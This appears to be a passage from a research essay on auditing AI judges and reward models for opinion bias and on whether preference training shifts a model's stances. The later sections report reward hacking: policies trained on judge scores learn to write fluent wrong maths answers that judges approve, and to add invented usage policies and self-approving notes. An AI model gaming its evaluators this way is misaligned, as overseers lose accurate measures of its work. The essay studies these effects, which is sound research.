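An audit needs many such pairs, with different arguments and answers as long as those the policy will write. When Radharapu and colleagues gave GPT-4o one-word answers to judge, it scored them all very low, so they settled on answers of up to 100 words. They had another copy of the model check that neither answer conceded the other side's point.

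Tone needs as much care as length. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, a study of automated grading, two models marked essays down for informal language and non-native phrasing. If the opposing memo quoted the cleaner in her own words and the supporting memo quoted a traffic engineer, the gap between their scores would partly measure this penalty. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the problem by presenting both stances in the same styles. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each of 24 prompts, reflecting opposite sides of a statement from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. The researchers then had each answer rewritten in 16 styles that varied in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Because both sides appear in every style, a judge's preference for particular styles cancels out of the average. Human checkers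 found 98.6% of the samples they examined valid.

The model that writes the pairs also has opinions, which can affect how well it argues. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) established four models' views on subjective questions, then had them debate both sides. The models persuaded the judge more often when they defended their own view. But when another model directly compared the quality of their arguments, it rated those for the opposite view higher. A single writing model could therefore bias every pair in the same direction, and the auditor cannot easily predict which. Using several writing models with different views, or human writers, helps. Both memos in a pair should come from the same writer, because judges also tend to favour their own outputs.

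Before using the pairs, the auditor should check stance and quality separately. For stance, the auditor can adapt the instructions in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), which require a model to measure only the direction and degree of support in an answer, ignore eloquence and argument quality, and count caveats only if they change the net support. Stance scores also need a reference point, because a balanced answer may not score zero. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges rated a clearly left-leaning answer at +50.1 on average, a clearly right-leaning one at −62.3 and a balanced one at +15.5. The right-leaning answer was more than twice as far from the balanced one as the left-leaning answer was, so scores of +50 and −50 would not show that two memos are equally one-sided.

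Quality is harder to check by machine, because a model that favours the charge may rate the supporting memo as better argued for that reason, which would hide the effect the auditor is looking for. People from both sides can judge quality better. Supporters and opponents should each accept the memo for their own side as a fair statement of it, and they should agree that neither memo has the better evidence.

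### Scoring the pairs in both orders

Language-model judges that compare two answers are often influenced by which one comes first. Most of the judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) favoured the first answer, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) still lists position among the known biases of such judges, along with a preference for longer answers. The auditor should therefore show each pair twice, once in each order.

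Suppose the judge picks the supporting memo with a probability of 62% when it comes first and 48% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.49 and −0.08. Their average, 0.20, is the stance gap for this pair, and half their difference, 0.28, is the effect of position. An auditor who always put the supporting memo first would report a 62% preference, but with the effect of position removed, the preference is only 55%. The calculation assumes that coming first adds the same amount to the log-odds of either memo.

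A judge that scores each answer separately has no position effect, but its preference can go unnoticed if it gives both memos the same number. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges often declared a tie when both sides argued well. The auditor should record whatever number the training algorithm receives, which may be the judge's expected score instead of the printed digit, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Scores near the top of the scale are another warning sign, since in *Implicit Grading Bias* both models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks however the researchers had altered the wording.

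### Estimating the gap and its uncertainty

Predicting a gap's effect takes far more data than showing that the gap exists. Suppose the auditor has 100 pairs of memos on the charge, and the gaps average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.08, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.36. The interval excludes zero, so the judge probably favours the charge. But if the auditor puts both ends of the interval into the exponential formula at τ = 0.1, the predicted share of answers supporting the charge, for a policy that starts evenly split, ranges from 61% to 97%. With 400 pairs, the interval narrows to 0.12 to 0.28 and the prediction to between 77% and 94%.

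A bootstrap gives an interval for the average gap without assuming that the gaps follow a normal distribution. The auditor draws 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and computes their average gap. The auditor repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) uses this method to find the smallest sample at which the interval for a grader's average bias excludes zero. Very small samples were often enough for traits such as grammar, where the bias was large and stable, but higher-order traits typically needed much larger ones. Detecting a judge's slight opinion on a public policy will probably also take a larger sample.

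The sample size is the number of different pairs, so scoring the same pair a hundred times does not increase it. Repetition removes random variation in the judge's answer but leaves any flaw in the pair itself. If the judge returns only its choice and no probability, the auditor needs even more data. With a win rate of 55%, the 95% interval excludes 50% only after about 380 independent comparisons.

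Each topic needs its own estimate, and testing many topics produces false alarms. If a judge has no lean on any of 40 topics, about two of the 95% confidence intervals will still exclude zero by chance. The auditor can require stronger evidence for each topic, or use new pairs to retest the topics that stand out.

### Does the judge's stated view predict its scores?

Asking the judge directly what it thinks of congestion charges would take much less work than using the memos, but finding a stable answer still takes some. Carro and colleagues put 300 subjective questions to each of their four models five times and took the most frequent answer as the model's view. They then reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its answer, which left only 145.

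Few studies have directly tested whether language-model judges give higher scores to arguments they agree with. Radharapu and colleagues came closest by comparing how often five models stayed neutral when answering contested questions and when judging opposing answers. The models could stay neutral by choosing "debatable" or a similar option when answering, or by declaring a tie when judging. All five were less neutral as judges when they compared two answers side by side. When they scored answers one at a time, the results varied by topic, and on some kinds of question they were more neutral as judges.

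A judge can call the congestion charge debatable and still favour the supporting memo, so a neutral reply does not show that it scores both memos equally. Neutrality rates also do not show whether a judge that supports the charge scores supporting memos higher. The opposing answers came from another copy of the same model, which may have argued better for its own side. When the researchers changed the debating models, the judge's rate of ties stayed much the same, and they infer that its stance is probably inherent. A constant rate of ties fits that inference, but it doesn't show which side the judge chose on any question.

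Research on "confirmation bias" in judges mostly doesn't test whether they reward their own opinions. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) falsely told judges that an expert had already reviewed a piece of work and reached a verdict. This claim overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, even though the judges could run code and inspect files. The experiment shows that judges defer to a confident claim, but the belief came from the prompt and the tasks had right answers, so it doesn't show whether judges reward opinions of their own.

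A direct test of whether a judge's stated views predict its scores would compare judges that disagree. Suppose one judge consistently supports congestion charges when asked, another opposes them, and both score the same 100 pairs of memos. If the supporting memos are slightly better written, both judges may favour them, the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.1. The difference in writing quality does not affect the 0.4 between those gaps, provided both judges give quality the same weight. If such differences matched the judges' stated views across many questions, auditors could treat a stated view as a warning of biased scoring. Until someone establishes this, they have to measure the scores.

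### Which way existing judges lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues ran a large version of the matched-pair test in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics, with instructions to keep style and length similar. Three publicly available reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. The largest model had the largest gap, although the three also differed in training data and method.

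To try to keep human preferences out of the training, the researchers then trained new reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements about subjects such as science and everyday facts. They first removed the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the trained models still scored left-leaning statements higher on average. A simple model that used only short sequences of words showed a similar lean on one dataset, so style may explain the result there. On the other three, its results had no clear relation to the reward models' lean, and the researchers could not identify what caused that lean.

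The lean varied by topic. Adding up the regression coefficients for the publicly available models shows that left-leaning statements on climate change scored about 1.4 points higher than right-leaning ones, while right-leaning statements on taxation scored about 0.1 points higher. A congestion charge is both an environmental measure and a tax, so an auditor can't tell from a judge's average lean which side of this question it will favour. The statements also differed in content, so a reward model may prefer a left-leaning statement on climate because its claim is better supported. The congestion memos rule out this explanation by giving identical facts.

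A judge's opinions can also be compared with those of survey groups. For *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score every answer option for 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted each model's scores into a probability distribution over the options and measured how closely it matched the answers of 60 demographic groups. How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the models were much more consistent in which groups they matched best. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). The models agreed most on how to rank income groups (0.91) and hardly at all on how to rank citizens and non-citizens (0.05). Switching to another of these reward models would therefore probably favour many of the same groups. Elle also found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could steer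 the models away from their social biases.

The groups the models matched best included people from the American South and people with less formal education, which is hard to reconcile with a simple left lean. But the two methods measure different things. If a reward model's scores for two options differ by only 0.2, Elle's conversion gives them probabilities of 55% and 45%. A model with small score differences may look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, regardless of which side the model slightly favours. To predict which opinions a trained model will echo, the auditor needs the size and direction of the score difference on each question, which a similarity index does not provide.

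Ghate and colleagues tested four prompted judges and two reward models on their crossed pairs without giving them information about the user. The judges tended to favour answers that placed less importance on God, national pride and respect for authority, and they differed most on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. They also had strong style preferences, mostly for long, formal and difficult text. When the researchers supplied a user's profile and the user's values matched one answer but their preferred style matched the other, the judges usually chose the answer in the preferred style. So a slight difference in tone between two memos could easily outweigh the difference in stance.

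### Searching every one-word answer

A matched-pair test can only find leans that somebody thought to test. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader method for reward models, called *exhaustive token search*. The researchers asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token (a word or word fragment) in their fixed vocabularies as the answer, so nobody had to guess in advance which answers would score high. Models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers, and those built on Gemma about 256,000. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

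Christian and colleagues (2026) used the method to trace such differences to the base model. They ranked the scores that ten reward models gave to words about achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends", across 54 versions of the prompt. Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and relationship words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words.

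The researchers then trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The difference between the two was largest at the start. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off and never closed. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took about 100,000 to bring the two families close together. But models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons, and another group's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000. That group's training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, and may have preserved its values too.

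A developer who carefully balances the preference data may therefore still get a judge that favors certain opinions, and should repeat the matched-pair test whenever the base model changes. It is unclear how far this applies to contested policy questions, since a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" does not determine a position on a specific policy such as congestion charges.

Token search has other limits. It can compare a judge's scores for "Yes" and "No" as answers to the question about the charge, but not its scores for two reasoned memos. The results depend on how the prompt frames the question. The ten reward models also tended to overvalue common words, so a higher score for "Yes" might reflect the word's frequency as well as the judge's opinion. Searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens gave similar results, but they don't cover every possible answer. Token search suits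 reward models that output a number quickly, but a prompted judge would have to make hundreds of thousands of separate judgments for each question.

### Automated search for unknown biases

A language model can also propose the hypotheses. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) sampled answers from several models, scored them with a reward model and asked a language model which features seemed to go with high scores. To test each feature, they had a model rewrite answers to change only that feature, then averaged the difference in reward. This is the stance gap calculation applied to any feature. A language model then suggested variations on the most promising features for another round. Finally, they tested the remaining features on new prompts with three different rewriting models, so that the result could not come from one rewriter's habits.

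When applied to a leading reward model across 20 topics, the method found 17 candidates, ten of which passed the final statistical test. Some would have been hard to guess. For example, when users asked for the assistant's opinion on political events or figures, the reward model favoured answers with three spaces between words. It also favoured answers that made up details about fictitious events.

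The search is poorly suited to finding opinions. It counts a feature as a bias only if the reward model favours it and a reference judge, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavours it. If both favour congestion charges, support for the charge can't appear on the list, however strongly the reward model favours it. The instructions also discourage features that require major changes to an answer, as reversing a recommendation often does. The search detects a feature most reliably when some sampled answers have it and others don't. In tests with biases that the researchers had planted, it often missed features that appeared in nearly all or almost none of the samples. If nearly all the sampled answers support the charge, the search is therefore unlikely to detect how the reward model treats opposition to it.

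An auditor can avoid the first problem by replacing the reference judge with one known to have the opposite leaning. Wang and colleagues point out that their method can compare any two judges, even if neither is better. The method would then list the features on which the two judges disagree, and the auditor could use matched pairs to test any opinion on the list.

### Measuring again after a rubric edit

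A measured gap applies only to the judge and instructions that were tested. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that seemingly natural changes to a rubric could shift a judge's preferences in a consistent direction, even though the changes kept the rubric's criteria and passed the usual validation. Accuracy in the affected domain fell by up to 27.9% while benchmark performance held steady. Policies trained on the judge's preferences under the edited rubric acquired the same shift.

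For the congestion memos, suppose a rubric's criterion is that an answer "weighs costs and benefits", and someone adds "with attention to people who have no alternative". Both memos mention the night-shift workers, but only the opposing memo treats their cost as decisive. The edit might change the gap from +0.20 to −0.10, and accuracy benchmarks would miss the change because this question has no correct answer. The auditor can detect it by scoring the same pairs under both rubrics and averaging the change in the gap across pairs. Any flaw in a pair that affects both scorings equally cancels out, so this comparison usually needs fewer pairs than the original estimate did.

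The same applies to anything else in the judge's prompt. Brown and colleagues found that even an offhand remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work flipped about one in ten correct verdicts. An auditor should therefore test the judge with the exact prompt that training will use, including any notes or example answers, and retest it when any of these change.

### Is a lean an error?

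If the audit finds a clear gap that supports the charge, the developer may ask whether to correct it. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a well-trained model should be expected to lean left. Developers want their models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which fits the moral priorities of the left. The published norms do not require models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives value more. Honesty means following scientific evidence, and climate change denial, for instance, is more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that a model trained on these norms must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

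Others see the same lean as a problem. Hagendorff quotes a statement in which Meta says it wants to remove bias from its Llama models and have them articulate both sides of contentious issues. Ghate and colleagues warn that judges with secular leanings could marginalise users whose values differ from those of the dominant culture. Hagendorff responds to calls for neutrality by arguing that true neutrality would mean indifference to harm.

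The argument is strongest where the lean consists of accepting facts. A judge that scored climate denial as highly as climate science would be politically neutral but factually wrong. The argument does not apply to the congestion memos, which report the same facts. Avoiding harm is not a reason to prefer either memo, since the charge would harm night-shift workers and not having it would harm bus passengers. Hagendorff also cites evidence that health tends to be better and inequality lower under left-leaning governments, but an average over many policies does not show whether a particular one is right.

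The measurements also count against the claim that the lean is inevitable. Fulay and colleagues found that right-leaning statements on taxation scored higher than left-leaning ones, even in models trained only to prefer true statements. Christian and colleagues trained different base models on identical data and got different values, so shared norms cannot explain every lean. The overall left lean of the truth-trained models is still consistent with Hagendorff's view of honesty, though nobody has explained that lean.

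A departure from neutrality can also be deliberate. Radharapu and colleagues note that developers may want a model to take a position on some disputed questions, for example where countries have different laws on alcohol. A stance gap on matched memos shows what the judge rewards, but we can call it an error only after deciding what the judge should reward. If the developer's published rubric gives extra weight to people without alternatives, a modest gap against the charge may be what the developer intended. If the rubric covers only clear reasoning and accurate facts, a gap in either direction reflects an opinion that nobody chose to include.

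## Experiments on whether preference training moves a model's opinions

A stance gap in the judge is a reason to expect the policy's opinions to move, but they may not if the run is short, the penalty is strong, or the policy never produces the rewarded stance. Only experiments can show what happens in practice, and their detailed results vary more than the papers' summaries suggest.

### Political views after human-feedback training

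Early evidence that preference training moves a model's opinions came from Anthropic. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used questions written by language models to test models with different amounts of training on human feedback. More of this training made the models express stronger political views on gun rights and immigration. The preferences came from people, so the finding is only indirect evidence about AI judges. It also doesn't separate the effect of the raters' opinions from other causes, as a paired-judge design would.

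Later work on political lean found a similar pattern. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Potter and colleagues in which 18 language models favoured Biden over Trump, more strongly after instruction tuning and human-feedback training. That comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two stages. Supervised fine-tuning alone may be enough to shift a model's political lean. The paper also cites work by Rozado in which a light round of such tuning moved models to arbitrary points on the political spectrum. To find out which stage changes a model's opinions, researchers have to measure those opinions between the stages.

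### What supervised fine-tuning sets

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions expressed during training by four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They saved copies of each model throughout training, asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

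The researchers fine-tuned each model on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chatbots, mostly GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Alpaca contains an earlier OpenAI model's answers to task-like instructions, and most of the answers that touch on the test topics take the supporting side. The fine-tuned models' answers soon resembled their training data. With WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, the neutral share hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 percentage points.

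### Did UltraFeedback leave those stances alone?

For the next stage, Bhatia and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs of answers. An AI model had rated the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and the better-rated answer in each pair counts as chosen and the other as rejected. They compared PPO, DPO and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't use the starting model as a reference, and it pushes the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one by a set margin. For PPO, they first trained a reward model on the pairs, so the policy learned from a judge that had learned from an AI model's ratings.

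They conclude that preference training causes little or no value drift, but their figures for three topics only partly support this. The table compares the change in the neutral share during fine-tuning on WildChat with the change during each kind of preference training that followed.

| Topic | Fine-tuning on WildChat | then PPO | or DPO | or SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
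| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The conclusion holds for abortion, where the later changes are small compared with the first, but not for climate change, where SimPO reversed nearly all of the gain in neutrality from fine-tuning. Support for climate action rose by 0.27 under SimPO and by 0.20 under PPO. Even the smaller increase means about 20 more answers in every hundred in favour of climate action, which is a change of stance in any ordinary sense.

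That is value drift, but it may not be the model echoing the judge's opinions. DPO used the same pairs, yet it raised support for climate action by only 0.01 and opposition by 0.10. The split was the same on immigration, where PPO and SimPO increased support and DPO mostly increased opposition. If the AI ratings had clearly favoured one side, all three algorithms should have moved towards it. Instead, all three reduced neutral answers on every topic in the table. If the ratings favoured direct answers over ones that begin "As an AI language model, I don't have personal opinions", that would explain the loss of neutral answers, even if the ratings favoured neither side.

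Bhatia and colleagues also trained on a dataset of human preference comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the stances on abortion stayed about where fine-tuning had left them.

### A weak signal in the preference pairs

They attribute the small changes to how rarely the chosen and rejected answers differ in stance. They picked out the pairs that resembled their test questions and measured the distance between the two answers' stance distributions. In both preference datasets, most distances were close to zero. The answers usually differed in style or tone, so an algorithm that learns from their differences learns about style and tone.

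This accounts for a weak signal, but in theory training needs very little signal. The PPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05. If a policy starts evenly split on climate action and ends at 70% support, its log-odds have risen by 0.85. At the optimum, that rise requires a stance gap of only 0.04, which is the gap of a judge that picks the supporting answer in 51 of 100 matched pairs. A chart of distances would not reveal such a slight preference, because the distances measure how far apart two answers are, not which side the rater chose. A reward model can also have a gap that was absent from its training pairs, since Christian and colleagues traced such gaps to the base model. The reward model's own stance gap on climate action still needs to be measured, as Bhatia and colleagues give no figure for it.

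### Training on answers that disagree

To test the effect of a clear signal, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once with instructions to support a position and once with instructions to oppose it. They then made two versions of the dataset, one with the supporting answer always labeled as chosen and one with the opposing answer always labeled as chosen. The versions differ only in these labels, so this is a paired-judge design in which the two judges disagree on every pair.

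The next table gives the change in the share of answers that take the rewarded side. It covers three of the 11 topics and both starting models, one fine-tuned on WildChat and the other on Alpaca.

| Topic and rewarded side | WildChat: PPO | DPO | SimPO | Alpaca: PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 | +0.11 | +0.41 | +0.14 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 | +0.35 | +0.68 | +0.07 |
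| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 | +0.42 | +0.11 | −0.03 |

The WildChat figures are for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The Alpaca figures are less reliable, because the paper's appendix lists exactly the same changes for this model and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One set is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which model the numbers belong to.

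DPO moved the WildChat model a long way in either direction. Training it to oppose immigration lowered support by 0.06 and raised opposition by 0.46, according to the appendix. The main text misleadingly gives 0.46 as the change in *support*. It also says DPO moves the model only partway when the rewarded stance was rare to begin with. This is true of the Qwen model on immigration, where opposition rose by 0.16, but not of the Llama model on abortion, where it rose by 0.90. For a rise that large, opposition must have started at no more than about 10% of answers and ended at 90% or above, which multiplies its odds more than 300 times.

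The effect of DPO's penalty weight is also unclear. The weight plays the role of τ, so in theory a smaller value should allow more drift. According to the main text, a smaller value produces less drift because it keeps the model closer to its starting point. This could happen in a short training run because DPO's gradient is proportional to the weight, although common optimisers largely cancel that factor. The appendix plots the result for three topics but gives no numbers. A developer who wants to limit drift should therefore test several values rather than rely on the main text's claim.

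### Why PPO hardly moved one model and moved another

PPO is the most relevant of the three algorithms because it is the only one in which a judge scores answers the policy has just written. When training started from the WildChat model, PPO with a reward model trained on entirely one-sided labels shifted opposition to immigration by 0.08 and did not change support. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect to the KL penalty, and they found somewhat larger drifts when they lowered its coefficient.

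The penalty can only be part of the reason. If a policy opposes immigration in 1% of its answers, shifting it to oppose immigration almost always incurs a penalty of at least 0.05 × log(100), or about 0.23. If the reward model learned to pick the opposing answer in nine out of ten pairs, its stance gap is 2.2, so the shift would increase the policy's reward by nearly ten times the penalty. Training to the optimum would therefore have reversed the policy's stance, and this run evidently stopped far short of that.

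One likely cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. DPO's was 20 times PPO's. SimPO used the same low rate as PPO, and although it has no penalty for departing from the starting model, it also moved the model much less than DPO did in most of these runs. The experiment therefore does not show how the algorithms compare when their updates are equally strong.

The starting model also matters. After fine-tuning on WildChat, the policy mostly doesn't take sides, and PPO can only reinforce what the policy writes. DPO doesn't have this limit, because the opposing answers are already in its data. The Alpaca model does take sides, and PPO raised its opposition to immigration by 0.37 when the labels favoured opposition and by 0.01 when they favoured support. Since only the labels differed, the judge's slant caused almost the whole shift. On eight of the 11 topics, PPO raised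 opposition more than DPO did. If the Alpaca figures are right for either model, this is the clearest published case of opinion echo under reinforcement learning, but the paper's summary omits it and says that PPO largely preserves the values set by fine-tuning.

A lack of varied answers doesn't explain everything, though, because PPO with UltraFeedback did move the WildChat model on climate change, by 0.20, even though the stance signal in that data was far weaker than in the synthetic pairs. The length of training may be the reason. Based on the reported settings, the UltraFeedback run made about 5,700 updates and the synthetic run about 890. The UltraFeedback run came close to its furthest point on climate change after roughly 1,200 updates (21% of training), when the synthetic run would already have ended.

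### What happens when a judge's approval is the only goal

Two studies from 2026 trained policies directly on the scores of language-model judges with no KL penalty. They show how quickly and how far a policy will shift toward whatever its judge rewards, though neither study was about opinions.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used school mathematics problems, where anyone can check the answer. The policies were Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. The judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was right. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's approval rate on new problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91 in 150 steps, while the share of its answers that were correct fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Wang tested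 12 combinations of policy and judge, and average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any of them. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy ended with practically every answer approved and 2% of them correct.

The approved mistakes were often fluent. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and even a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

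Wang also ran a control that rewarded only correct answers. With this reward, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, so the judge's scores caused its lack of progress when it was trained on them. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even in the control, so its flat accuracy may have been due more to the short training run than to the judge.

The judges in this experiment were all much better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Under the idealised analysis in *Rate or Fate?*, that should have been enough for training without a KL penalty to eliminate wrong answers. But the analysis assumes a checker that errs at fixed rates. These judges' mistakes followed a pattern, so the policy could learn to write the kind of wrong answer they accepted. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy's wrong answers that passed a threshold fixed before training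 rose from about 27% to 86%.

That share also rose quickly, covering 30% of the distance from its starting level to complete acceptance in about 17 steps. By then, the policy's KL divergence from its starting model was between 5.0 and 7.3 per answer, whereas moving an evenly split question to 88% support takes a divergence of only 0.33. A run like this one therefore diverges more than enough to change a policy's opinions, provided that the reward favors the change.

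Training exploited better judges' errors less. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's approval rate rose only from 0.47 to 0.58, and its accuracy held steady. This protection may not extend to opinions. A stronger judge makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, but a question about a congestion charge may have no wrong answer, and a stronger judge may apply its preference more consistently than a weak one would.

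Liu and colleagues studied open-ended requests. They used the large model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. When those judges scored without reasoning first, the policies earned steadily higher rewards in training while their scores from the large model began to fall. When the judges reasoned first, the large model's scores rose too, but largely because the policies had learned to produce the invented usage policies and self-approving notes described earlier. One policy with 8 billion parameters used this method to win about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judged by GPT-4.1. Approval from a second judge is therefore weak evidence of quality if the same trick raises both judges' scores.

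Before any policy training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with the large model on a fixed set of answers than they later did in their effects on training. A stance gap measured on an auditor's memos also comes from a fixed set of answers, and a policy under strong optimisation may soon write answers that look nothing like those memos.

Neither study measured its policies' stances before and after training, and the results don't show which way opinions would have moved. A judge's bias toward fluently written calculations affects its scores on every problem in the training set, so the push in one direction builds up quickly, while a preference for congestion charges affects only the scores on prompts about that subject or a related one. An exploit can also replace an opinion in a policy's answers. A policy that learns to refuse and then praise its own refusal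 takes no side on the charge, and an auditor would code its answers as neutral whatever the judge's opinion.

### Rewards with a political slant

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) varies the political slant of the reward. The researchers turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored criteria and used the 89 that mattered for their experiments. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores. They first fitted the weights to the rankings of the model they were about to train, then raised the weight on conservative argument in steps, lowering the weight on liberal argument by the same amount each time.

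At each setting, the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer to every prompt from a fixed pool and fine-tuned the model on those answers. They used three models of 12 to 20 billion parameters and 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics. Another model judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would receive each answer more favourably. As the weight on conservative argument increased, all three models' answers became more conservative, even on topics left out of training. Together, the settings for political lean and helpfulness changed the models' behaviour about as much as existing models differ from one another, and sometimes more.

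The prompts, candidate answers and training procedure stayed the same, so only the judge's slant can explain the differences between settings. Opinions also shifted on untrained topics, so a slant can spread to questions the judge never scored.

But this experiment used selection followed by supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to best-of-N sampling than to reinforcement learning. The policy didn't write new answers in response to the rewards, so the slant couldn't compound from one update to the next. The researchers also generated candidates that varied along the dimensions they meant to adjust, which ensured that there were conservative answers to select. They set the slant by hand as an explicit term in the reward, and an accidental preference in a judge may be much weaker.

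Phan and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a judge that scored political slant, but they rewarded answers in the middle. For each topic, they prepared one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer as reference points. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each of the trained model's answers from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and a score of 3 earned the highest reward. To discourage evasive answers, they multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score and mixed in other prompts for which they rewarded only helpfulness. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on roughly 1,000 prompts.

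The model's writing about politics changed a great deal. Its score for treating paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, with the same tone and framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. GPT-5.5 did the scoring instead of the training judge. The model's views on subjects outside the training prompts also shifted. When choosing between outcomes for different groups of people, it came closer to valuing lives equally across race, religion and political orientation.

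The trained model's preferences between public policies are harder to interpret. Phan and colleagues had the model choose between American policy proposals and placed it on a map with US politicians. They describe its preferences as more centrist in the text, but say in the map's caption that it stayed in the same range as before. At most, a reward for balanced writing moved the policy preferences modestly. This is unsurprising, because a judge that scores the midpoint highest favours neither side unless its idea of the midpoint is off-centre. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent asymmetry in the reference answers would become the trained model's definition of balance. They audited the reference answers for asymmetry, but didn't train a second model on deliberately lopsided ones.

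No known experiment from 2026 trains a model online against a judge with a known slant on politics or public policy and then measures the model's stances. The nearest test remains the PPO runs by Bhatia and colleagues, in which the reward model learned from labels that always favoured one side. Real judges are far less one-sided. No one has yet tested whether online training against a judge that favours one side 55% of the time would produce the large shifts that the exponential formula predicts.

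### When a judge's slant reaches the policy

For small changes, the theory predicts that a stance's share shifts by about *p*(1 − *p*) · Δ/τ, where *p* is the starting share. In an unfinished run, the number and size of the updates also limit the shift. Because these quantities multiply, opinions barely move if any one of them is close to zero, which helps explain the mixed results. In UltraFeedback, the preferred and rejected answers seldom disagreed, so Δ was probably small. In the synthetic PPO runs from the WildChat start, Δ was large, but the policy rarely took the rewarded side and the run was short. Gaebler and colleagues had a built-in slant, candidates on both sides and no penalty, and their models' opinions shifted in step with the strength of the slant.

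Current practice leaves out some of these protections. Developers often switch off the KL penalty, and runs of several hundred steps are common. On topics like abortion, the main protection for most assistants is probably their habit of not taking sides, which leaves the judge little to reinforce. But training on UltraFeedback weakened that habit on all three topics in the first table.

This protection is weaker on ordinary questions of public policy. An assistant asked about abortion may well decline to give a view, but a city official who asks whether to adopt a congestion charge expects a recommendation. If the assistant recommends the charge in some answers and advises against it in others, a slanted judge can score one side higher. An audit that tests only the most heated topics could find stable neutrality there and miss a large shift in the assistant's advice on the charge.

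## Traits that pass through scores on unrelated text

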